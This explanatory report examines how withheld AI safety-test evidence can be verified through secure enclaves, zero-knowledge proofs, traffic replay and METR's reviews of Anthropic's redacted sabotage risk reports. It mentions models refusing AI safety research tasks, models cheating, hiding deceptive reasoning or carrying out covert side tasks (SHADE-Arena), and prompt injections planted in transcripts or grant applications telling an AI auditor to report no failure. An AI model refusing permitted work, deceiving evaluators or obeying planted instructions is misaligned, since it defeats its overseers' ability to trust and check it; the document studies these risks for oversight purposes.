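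Every "pass" from Zhu and Chang's software comes with a warning that it applies only to transactions that reached the ticket issuer. Zhao and colleagues likewise say an auditor can't establish that "no action bypassed every recorded path". The invented firm could therefore prove at most that it has reported every conversation that went through a named service between two dates. That proof is useful if the service is the only way to reach Model X, but much less useful when a developer tests its own model on its own computers, because those tests need not go through anyone else's system.

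## Can secure hardware vouch for an evaluation that outsiders may not see?

Suppose the developer of Model X won't give the model's weights to the testing firm, and the firm won't show the developer its 500 test items. Neither wants to run the test on the other's computers, and the hospital can't watch the test wherever it runs. They could run it inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed-off part of a processor. Tang suggests using enclaves for system-card tests.

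The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the rest of the machine never receives. The computer's owner can switch the enclave off but can't read or alter what is inside. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a digest of the software it loads, called the measurement, and signs it with a private key that stays inside the chip. This signed report is the attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* lists three things for a reader to check:

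1. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
2. The measurement matches that of the approved software.
3. The report includes a random number that the reader has just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

The second check means little unless somebody has published the source code and outsiders can build it and get the same digest. Otherwise the hospital learns that a particular program ran, but not what the program does.

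### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how to run a safety test this way when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. Applied to the invented test, the protocol has six steps:

1. The enclave starts, creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and publishes an attestation that covers its software and its public key.
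2. The developer and the firm each check the attestation, so they know that only this enclave can decrypt what they send.
3. The developer encrypts and sends the weights of Model X. The firm does the same with its test items and scoring code.
4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area where neither the model nor the scoring code can interfere with the rest of the enclave.
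5. The scoring code outputs one aggregate result, such as 12 failures in 500.
6. The chip signs an attestation that ties this result to a digest of the model and a digest of the test. The enclave publishes it in a transparency log and shuts down.

The developer never sees the test items, the firm never sees the weights, and the hospital sees neither. But the firm can't invent the 500 conversations or attach the result for version 3.0 to version 3.1, because the enclave that ran the test also computed the digests. An ordinary signature wouldn't give the hospital that assurance.

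Step 6 of the paper's pseudocode signs the two digests but not the result, which the enclave publishes separately. This looks like a mistake, since the text says the attestation covers the result, but anyone who copied the pseudocode would let a dishonest operator replace the result with a better one.

A further stage lets the hospital check that it is using the model that was tested. An enclave at the developer's end fetches the published attestation, loads the model and compares the digests. If they differ, the enclave shuts down. If they match, each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, its test result, the prompt and the reply. *Silent Updates* found that no provider gave outsiders a way to confirm which model was answering, and this stage would provide one. The certificate should also include digests of the instructions and filters around the model, because the developer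 can change those without changing the weights.

This stage works only if the developer serves its model from enclaves. Some smaller companies already do, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*).

### What it costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run language models. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with its weights rounded to 4-bit precision to save memory. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

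| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the model | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

(The 2.4% in the table is a real measurement. It matches the invented certificate's failure rate by coincidence.)

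The enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU, $5.80 to $0.12. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure is for the ordinary processor, which costs $2.61. At these speeds, 500 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would take just over three days and cost $29 in the enclave, compared with 41 minutes and 60 cents on the GPU.

The enclave itself did little harm to accuracy, since the same 4-bit model scored about as well outside it. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the accuracy gap between the enclave and the GPU to lower precision and a shorter input limit. The gap matters if a developer tests a reduced model and sells the full one. In an optional first stage of the protocol, an enclave shrinks the model and attests that the small version came from the large one, but the two may still behave differently.

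GPUs with a confidential mode, which extends the enclave to the GPU, have since removed most of the extra cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected such GPUs to bring it down to about five times the normal price. In 2026, researchers measured much less:

- Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system that attests several operations on language models, including evaluations, on an Nvidia H100. It added less than 11% to the time for common operations.
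- Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that confidential mode cut total output by 15% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 17% for one with 30 billion. (They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed.)
- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a model with 229 billion parameters on newer B200 chips and lost about 1.5% of the speed with four GPUs and 3% with eight.

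The GPU calculates as fast as before. The delays come from encrypting the data and commands that pass between chips, so speed depends heavily on the software set-up. Asad and Grunseid measured a 34% to 39% loss of speed on a small model with standard software. Patches that let the GPU keep working during these transfers removed nearly all of the loss on a single GPU. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, and they did not test security.

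Model size is also less of an obstacle than it was. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still named the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation. Asad and Grunseid have since run a 397-billion-parameter model across eight GPUs in one machine, though they didn't test models spread over several machines.

Companies have begun to try this for evaluations. Google DeepMind announced a pilot in August 2026, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents as a way to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (Morrison) describes how the startup EQTY Lab verified benchmark results for a brain-imaging model without rerunning the work or showing the underlying information to the outside auditor. Morrison, who works at EQTY Lab, puts the computing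 overhead at 10%.

### An AI auditor inside the enclave

A scoring program can check only what its programmers anticipated. A regulator might also have questions that take some judgement to answer, such as whether the firm's private rubric matches its published description, or whether the judge model graded a withheld transcript correctly.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes putting a language model in the enclave as an auditor. The owner of the private material lets the auditor list, read and search the files. An outside verifier sends questions, and the auditor can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Before the first question, the owner hands over a signed list of digests for all the files, so the owner can't swap a file during the audit. The owner and the auditor also sign a hash chain of everything the auditor requests and receives.

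The short answers limit how much can leak. Each reply is one of four options, so it carries at most two bits of information, and a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. That is too little to reveal a 256-bit encryption key or a model's weights. This limit doesn't protect small secrets, because about 20 yes-or-no questions can pick out one name from a list of a million. Rowstron suggests that the owner could approve each question in advance. This would protect the name but would also let the owner refuse awkward questions.

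In the invented case, the hospital could use its 40 questions to ask, for each of the 40 withheld transcripts, whether Model X failed. If the auditor answered each question clearly and the hospital trusted the answers, the worst-case range of 1.8% to 9.8% would shrink to a single figure.

The hospital must still decide how much to trust the answers. Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 computer-science papers, treating the code as private. A second AI model acted as the verifier, breaking broad questions into simple ones and summing up the answers. Two of the broad questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether the code produced the paper's results. When Rowstron supplied the wrong paper, the system correctly answered no all 42 times. With the right paper, it answered yes 37 of 42 times, and Rowstron judged the other five answers fair.

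The system was less reliable on matters of opinion. Three other questions concerned only the code, such as whether it seemed complete, so changing the paper should not have affected the answers. Yet 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed between the two rounds. Rowstron thinks these were mostly borderline cases. But the system also called one project complete when a coding tool with full access found only empty shells in its source files. An attestation would show that the approved auditor gave this answer but would not reveal that it was wrong.

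The trial didn't test whether the design keeps private code secret. Rowstron emulated the enclave in software, and the auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for analysis, so Google would have seen the code. A small model could run inside the enclave but would probably give worse answers. Confidential GPUs should ease this trade-off. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a test in which language models processed several parties' data on an H100 in confidential mode while a model from another vendor supervised them.

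The owner can also try to manipulate the auditor. The invented firm could plant an instruction in a transcript for any AI reader to report no failure. Rowstron accepts that the auditor has to read such text and relies on deterrence, because the signed chain preserves evidence of the manipulation. However, only the owner can decrypt the detailed log, so the hospital would need a court order to see it, or would have to ask the auditor whether it had found any planted instructions.

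In the grant-evaluation design, applicants can cause the same problem by hiding instructions in white text or file metadata. The software removes hidden content before the model reads an application, and records anything suspicious in a report for the auditor. This filtering would be harder with safety-test transcripts, because the simulated user's attempts to manipulate Model X are part of the evidence.

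### What an attestation leaves open

In the Attestable Audits protocol, the enclave has no permanent storage and shuts down after outputting one number, so the transcripts are lost unless the scoring code saves them in some form. If they are lost, the hospital has good evidence that the judge model counted 12 failures but can never find out whether that count was correct. The firm could avoid this by having the enclave encrypt the transcripts for a custodian and include the transcripts' Merkle root in the attested result.

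The grant-evaluation design keeps more information. For each application, the enclave signs a bundle containing the output, a trusted timestamp, the measurement of the model and rubric, and digests of the original file, the cleaned-up text and the output. If an applicant appeals, an auditor can confirm that the approved set-up scored the submitted file and that nobody changed the score afterwards. With a similar bundle for every conversation, the invented certificate would have 500 attested records. Nobody has yet measured how well the grant design works.

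An attestation also can't show that the test is any good. If the firm's 500 items are too easy, the chip will still sign the inflated score, and the hospital would struggle to notice because it can't see the items. In the protocol, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand, so the hospital must rely on the regulator's judgement. Someone also has to decide which measurements count as approved. The grant-evaluation paper recommends an independent body for this, because an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest.

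Someone could also run 20 campaigns in an enclave, discard all but the best, and publish that one with a genuine attestation. Secret test items help only if the firm is independent of the developer. In that case the developer can't rehearse without the items, and the firm has to upload them for each run.

The log doesn't solve this by itself, because the computer's owner controls the enclave's connection to the outside world and could block an unwelcome result. Schnabl and colleagues leave such interference out of their analysis. However, their protocol publishes an attestation when the enclave starts, before anyone knows the result. If the log also included these startup attestations, they would work like the numbered tickets described earlier, and a reader could see which runs had started without producing a result.

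Trusting an attestation also requires trusting the chip maker, because anyone who obtained its signing keys could produce a valid attestation for a test that never took place. In the prototype, Amazon supplies both the secure hardware and the cloud service, so trusting the attestation means trusting the company that runs the computer. Chantasantitam and colleagues rely on both Intel and Nvidia. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in secure hardware, so a reader also needs to know whether any known flaw affected the chip and software that signed the attestation.

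Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes it harder to fake a result, but it also makes a leak more likely because each enclave holds another copy of the weights and test items.

### Recording the traffic and running it again

Two rival governments might not be able to agree on a chip maker to trust. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a system for that case. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

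The proposal leaves the AI chips as they are and records what passes in and out of them:

1. Simple devices on the network cables compute digests of all the traffic to and from a group of AI servers. Only the digests go to the verifier.
2. The owner of the servers keeps the traffic itself, or the means to reproduce it.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the digests at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a guarded set of computers on the owner's own site.
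4. At least three separate systems, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check the data against the digests and run the same computation again.
5. If all of them agree, a short verdict goes out over a cable that both sides can monitor.

No party has to trust another's computer. If the verifier's machine put secrets in its output, that output would differ from the output of the owner's machine, and nothing would be released.

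The systems can't confirm a computation if the model's output varies from run to run. Cankaya argues that the owner can remove this variation by recording the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the model processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated an exact replay for a 4-billion-parameter model.

Random checks give strong assurance about the overall traffic. If 3,000 checks find no fault, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the computations were misreported, regardless of the total number. Random checks are much less useful for finding a few hidden test runs. In one of Cankaya's examples, a large group of servers handles 17 billion requests a day. If the invented firm's 200 missing conversations were single requests among them, 10,000 random checks would have about a 1 in 8,500 chance of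 including any of them. The verifier would do better to demand all the traffic from the machines and hours of the test.

Unlike an enclave, this system would keep a trace of every run on the monitored servers, including runs the developer would rather not disclose. It couldn't detect runs on other computers. It would also need guards or cameras, cabling inspections, and shielding against hidden radio signals, and nobody has yet built the whole system. Trusting the chip makers is far more practical for a hospital choosing a chatbot.

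## Can a zero-knowledge proof replace the withheld evidence?

Unlike an enclave, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't require the reader to trust a chip maker. It is a short file that lets a reader check, without seeing the private inputs, that somebody did a computation correctly. The developer of Model X could keep the weights on its own computers, run the invented firm's 500 test items there, and publish the score with a proof. The hospital would run a checking program on the proof.

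### The statement to prove

Take a simple version of the invented test, in which each item is one prompt and a fixed program scores the replies. The developer has to prove that there exist weights that match this commitment and that, on these inputs and under this architecture, give this score. In symbols:

∃ *W*, *r*: *C* = Commit(*W*; *r*) and Score(*f*(*W*, *x*₁), …, *f*(*W*, *x*₅₀₀)) = 12

| Part of the statement | Public or hidden |
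|---|---|
| *C*, the commitment to the weights | Public |
| *f*, the architecture (the calculation that turns weights and a prompt into a reply) | Public |
| *x*₁ to *x*₅₀₀, the test items | Public |
| The scoring rule and the result, 12 failures | Public |
| *W*, the weights | Hidden |
| *r*, the random number in the commitment | Hidden |
| Every intermediate value in the calculation | Hidden |

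The replies can be public or hidden, depending on whether the proof covers the scoring.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the two properties that matter most here. Soundness means that a cheating developer has only a negligible chance of making a proof of a false statement that passes. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about the hidden parts except that the statement is true.

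Most systems need a stronger form of soundness, in which the developer must hold the weights. With a Pedersen commitment, for example, every set of weights matches *C* for some choice of *r*, so proving only that matching weights exist would mean very little.

### How to check a calculation without repeating it

Running a language model mostly involves computing very long sums. Many proof systems, including the one by Liang and colleagues, check these sums with a method called sumcheck.

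Suppose four hidden numbers are 3, 5, 2 and 7, and the developer claims that they add up to 17. The developer splits them into two pairs, which add up to 8 and 9, and sends the straight line 8 + *x*, which equals 8 at *x* = 0 and 9 at *x* = 1. The checker confirms that 8 + 9 = 17 and picks a random number, say 10. The developer must now show that the line's value at *x* = 10, which is 18, is correct. This claim is about the sum of two numbers instead of four. Another round reduces it to a claim about a single number, which the checker compares with the commitment.

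If the developer had claimed a total of 18, it would have had to send a wrong line. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the next claim would also be false unless the random number fell exactly where they cross. Liang and colleagues draw their random numbers from about 2²⁵⁵ possibilities, so this practically never happens. Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so 23 rounds are enough for 8 million numbers.

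The proof works backwards through the model. It reduces a claim about the last layer's output to claims about that layer's weights and its input, which is the previous layer's output. For steps that aren't sums, the developer shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. To avoid a live exchange, most systems compute the "random" numbers by hashing everything the developer has sent so far, so the whole proof fits in a file.

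Checking is cheap, but the developer has to account for every intermediate value, which makes proving far slower than running the model.

### The first proofs of model evaluations

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, brought this idea to evaluations. (A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no live exchange.) Their scheme has four steps:

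1. The developer converts the model into a list of arithmetic constraints. This produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them, and commits the developer to the weights.
2. The model answers the test items in the usual way.
3. The developer proves each answer, and every proof includes the same digest of the weights. The developer then combines the proofs into one claim about the score.
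4. Later, a user who doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that it came from weights with that digest.

The developer can combine the proofs in two main ways. It can bundle them, so that readers see every output and can calculate other measures, such as whether a face-recognition system is less accurate for some groups. Or it can make a further proof that reveals only the final score. This keeps the outputs private, but readers can check only the claim the developer chose to make.

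The fourth step lets a company answer its customers immediately and prove the answers later. Each challenge covers only one answer, so South and colleagues suggest challenging answers at random to discourage cheating on the others.

The models were tiny. Proving one output took 3.1 seconds for an image classifier with 19,800 parameters and 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) for a language model with 250,000 parameters. Checking the language model's proof took 2.7 seconds. Each token a language model writes needs its own proof, so at that speed, proving 500 replies of 1,000 tokens each would have taken one machine about 44 years.

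Specialised systems were already much faster. zkLLM, from the same year, proved a 13-billion-parameter model's calculations on 2,048 tokens in under 15 minutes, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

### How far the method had come by late 2026

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) presents ZK-DeepSeek, a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. ZK-DeepSeek divides the calculation into small pieces, proves each one, and merges the proofs in pairs, so the final proof stays at 32 to 36 kilobytes and takes about a third of a second to check. But Wang timed only single components, not a complete reply, on an input of 24 tokens. Proving one matrix multiplication took 204,138 seconds, or more than two days, and the attention part of each layer has eleven matrix multiplications. About 95% of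 that time was spent on proofs about the weights, which Wang says later runs can reuse.

Liang and colleagues report 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They timed the operations separately on synthetic inputs of 512 tokens and added up the results, so these figures also don't measure a complete audit.

Their system also proves a different score, which measures how low a probability a model assigns to a given text, so the model doesn't write anything. An auditor could supply 500 example refusals and learn how much probability Model X assigns to them, but this wouldn't show how often Model X refuses in a real conversation.

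Two systems from November 2026 come closer to a real test. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved complete runs of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Proving a run of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. If every item in the invented test were that long, 500 proofs would take about 13 hours and cost $32. The proofs would fill 66 gigabytes and take one processor core about 2.6 hours to check.

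Solberg's proofs are sound but not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so the system suits open models.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which hides the weights. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method that shares the model's name, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt and about 21 seconds to check the proof. According to Solberg, batches of 24 raise the speed to about 111 tokens per second, or roughly 9 seconds per prompt. By default, each proof confirms only the one token that follows the prompt. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard.

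| System | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 2,781 s per token | 0.7 MB | 2.7 s | Yes |
| Wang (ZK-DeepSeek), 2025 | 671 billion | 204,138 s for one matrix multiplication | 32–36 KB | 0.3–0.4 s | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues (zkLLMPoT), 2026 | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s for 512 tokens, summed from parts | 17–20 MiB | Under 0.5 s | Yes |
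| Solberg (Sable), 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s | No |
| Anthropic (FlashProve), 2026 | 400 billion | 58.8 s for one token after 1,024 | 18.8 MB | 21 s | Yes |

The rows give different measurements taken on different hardware, so they can't be used to rank the systems. They do show that model size is no longer the main obstacle.

A more serious problem is that all five systems prove results for a version of the model that uses only integers, whereas companies normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. The two integer models that Solberg ran on standard tests scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals, so the average score may change very little, but one different token can change the rest of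 a reply. So unless the developer serves the integer version of Model X to customers, a proof that it had 12 failures is only indirect evidence about the model customers use.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving random samples of the floating-point calculation that actually ran. This method tolerates some errors, and by default a response can pass even if just under half of its tokens break the rules. That is too loose for a safety test, where one sentence can decide the verdict. Lowering the limit to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. Song's prototype already took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

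### Random sampling, tools and AI graders

Language models usually choose each token partly at random. Solberg's system can prove that the model followed its sampling rule with a given seed, and that the reply stopped where it should have. The seed must come from someone other than the developer, who could otherwise try several seeds and keep the best reply. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, and Liang and colleagues' system doesn't need to because its model doesn't generate text.

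Tool use is harder to verify. If an agent searches the web or runs a program, a proof can show that the model requested the action and how it used the result, but not that the result was genuine. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs. South and colleagues had a similar problem with coding tests, where a proof that keeps the model's code private would also have to cover running that code.

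An AI grader is another model, so it needs its own commitment and proofs. The full version of the invented test uses three models: the simulated user, Model X and the judge. The proofs would have to show that each message passed unchanged between models, and a final proof would count the verdicts. Song suggests a separate commitment for each additional model. None of these papers contains a proof of a complete agent evaluation.

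A zero-knowledge proof could replace part of the withheld evidence. If the invented firm withheld 40 transcripts, it could prove that the judge marked exactly 3 of them as failures, and the hospital would no longer have to trust the firm about the judge's count of 12. But the judge may have been wrong, and nobody could regrade the conversations from the proof alone.

### What a proof takes for granted

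*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines what cryptographic certificates of AI models leave unproved. The researchers are concerned that a sound proof covers only the statement in it, while a hospital wants to know how the model will treat its own patients. They don't dispute the mathematics.

The first assumption is that the test data were chosen fairly. If the developer knew the 500 items in a fixed test before it settled on the model's weights, the score predicts little about performance on other items. In one of Luck and colleagues' experiments, a model passed with over 99% accuracy on the audit data but scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. They reviewed nine published certification schemes and found that six were at least partly exposed to this problem.

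Their remedy is to fix the order of events. The developer commits to the model, then the auditor draws fresh test data, and only then does the developer make the proof. Liang and colleagues use the same order. In both designs the developer sees the test items, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model. Luck and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 items, a model whose true error rate is more than four percentage points above the limit has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. Their formula is conservative, and a test with few failures needs fewer items, but replacing them for every audit would still be expensive.

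The developer can also prove a score on hidden items by publishing only a digest of the test set. South and colleagues suggest this for comparing two models on the same private test. But a reader who knows nothing else about the items can't tell whether a good score means anything.

A proof also depends on honest inputs. Some certificates concern how a developer trained a model, such as whether the training protected people's privacy, and the developer supplies the training data. Luck and colleagues say such data is difficult to validate without further cryptography. Each person could sign their own record, but nobody has yet worked out how to do this efficiently. In the invented test, the hospital would also have to trust the source of the simulated user's instructions and the judge's rubric.

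The certified weights must also be those of the deployed model. The commitment can be used to check this only if the developer also proves that some of its answers to customers came from the committed weights, as in South and colleagues' fourth step. As with an attestation, the commitment should also cover the instructions and filters around the model. The developer may also have discarded runs with worse results, which is possible with any certificate.

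### Proofs compared with secure hardware

Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a standard system needs to read the same prompt.

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 40 to 90 times the ordinary computation | Usually under 20% extra on recent GPUs |
| Trust | The cryptography and the proof software | The chip maker, its keys and the enclave's software |
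| Scope | Usually an integer version of one model; graders need their own proofs, and tool results remain unproved | Any software that fits in the enclave, including the ordinary model and the judge |
| Test items | The developer normally sees them | The developer need not see them |

For most evaluations, secure hardware is the better choice today because it is cheaper and can cover the whole test. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra cost when the parties can't agree on a chip maker to trust, or when a certificate must remain checkable after someone finds a flaw in the hardware.

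The developer could also save money by proving only some of the replies. It would commit to all 500, and the hospital would then choose 50 at random for the developer to prove, as it would when spot-checking for missing transcripts.

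## How much does it help if one outside reviewer sees everything?

Proofs and enclaves work best when a program can compute the result. But many of the most important claims about advanced models, such as the claim that a model is very unlikely to sabotage its developer's work, rest on arguments. The evidence for them includes staff surveys, incident records and training details. For these claims, companies usually let an outside reviewer read the full document and tell the public whether the redactions matter. METR has published a series of such reviews since 2025, mostly of Anthropic's reports.

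### Questions only the developer can answer

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. An outsider who can only send questions to a model can't discover some facts that would make the test misleading. For example, the developer might have trained the model to do worse on certain tasks. METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

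OpenAI reviewed the write-up before publication. Sato, who works at METR, later listed what METR had redacted: details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone.

METR used a similar checklist with Anthropic two months later. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that sabotage risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues call the report practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety policy. Anthropic released it with an internal review and one by METR.

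METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the checklist's ten assumptions but not Anthropic's answers. One concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If a developer penalises a model for writing about deception there, the model may learn to hide such thoughts.

Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. METR asked for details, which a reader of the public version would have had no reason to do. Anthropic then looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

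Even a reviewer with the unredacted report sees mainly what the developer has written down or agreed to show, so METR still had to take much on trust. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account wasn't substantially inconsistent with the checklist. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

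### Four criteria for a redaction

METR judged the redactions in the pilot report by four criteria, and used the same four the following year:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information did the company remove, and how much? |
| Justification | Do the company's public reasons fit what it removed? |
| Balance | Is the result a fair compromise between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency? |
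| Materiality | Do the redactions bear on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report? |

The pilot's redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. METR confirmed this so readers would know Anthropic had removed nothing else from the text. The only material redactions concerned how Opus 4 differed from an earlier model and from Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details but asked for a summary, which Anthropic added.

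METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, covers a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the full text, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. A footnote gives the reason for each removal.

| Anthropic's stated reason | Passages | METR's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 4 | Appropriate overall, though one passage contained no intellectual property and was commercially sensitive instead |
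| Public safety | 1 | "Public safety and operational security" would be more accurate |

METR judged that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted information did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

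An outside reviewer who sees everything helps readers, who can't otherwise tell whether a redaction marked "public safety" hides a security procedure or an embarrassing result. But whether a redaction matters depends on which conclusion the reviewer has in mind.

Suppose a reviewer reads all 500 transcripts from the invented test, including the 40 withheld ones, and announces a failure rate below 10%. The hospital learns nothing, because it already knew the worst case was 9.8%. If the reviewer instead announces a rate below 5%, the hospital can conclude that at most 15 of the 40 failed, since 16 would bring the total to 25, or exactly 5%. That narrows the possible range to between 1.8% and 4.8%, but a hospital with a limit of 3% still can't decide. The reviewer would help every reader more by giving the number of failures among the 40, which reveals nothing dangerous.

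### Concerns that Anthropic answered in private

Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR about the Opus 4.6 report, and some of this information never reached the public version. METR marked the criticisms that it changed as a result. In the updated review, it had downgraded one and dropped two:

| METR's original concern | What Anthropic told METR | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
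| Too little information on whether training tasks rewarded power-seeking | More results from automated scans of the tasks, and a basic human check of the 4% that one scan had failed to cover | Downgraded from significant to minor |
| No analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused AI safety research tasks less often than earlier models | Some information about the cause | Dropped |
| No evidence on whether the model writes out its reasoning when it decides to cheat | That it generally did so in the test in question | Dropped |

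A reader can't check any of these changes, and in the second case doesn't know what caused the change. METR says it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave each piece of private information out of its report. So METR applied its four criteria to the five marked gaps, but not to the unmarked evidence that had changed its mind.

Private answers sometimes made METR more cautious. Anthropic had run SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden side task without attracting attention. It told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to carry out such tasks, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

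METR also learned how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in scale and training. It concluded that the changes were plausibly too large for the older model's behaviour to offer strong reassurance about the newer one. METR reworded this point to reveal less during Anthropic's review of the draft, which was the only redaction to METR's own text.

Anthropic handled another concern better. It had dismissed the results of one sabotage test as unreliable because the model hadn't shown its full ability, but METR still wanted the score. Anthropic told METR that the score was low, then added information to the report so that the explanation was no longer only in private messages. This allowed METR to remove the concern completely.

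Anthropic revised its report during the review, so METR published reviews of both the February and March versions. METR recommends the February review, which covers the report as METR first received it. METR expected the final public version to match the March version in content but perhaps not word for word. If Anthropic had signed a list of commitments to the report's passages, as described earlier for transcript 137, readers could have confirmed that their copy matched the text METR read, apart from the marked gaps.

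METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about one of the four main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad intentions from the company's tests. It also said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

### Accepting a conclusion but not the evidence

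In May 2026 METR went further and endorsed Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting the published case for it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet automate research, so the risk of a catastrophe by that route was very low.

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. It asked whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. METR obtained the questions and some information about how Anthropic had followed up the answers, and found several problems:

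- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%.
- Five employees had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their views, which could have pushed the result towards lower risk.
- One of the five never directly answered the question again. As METR explains in its original review, Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.
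- The survey's introduction said that Anthropic would use the answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

The first problem is that very different beliefs leave the same record, so the record isn't sufficient in Zhu and Chang's sense. Surveying more employees wouldn't fix this.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested the model itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

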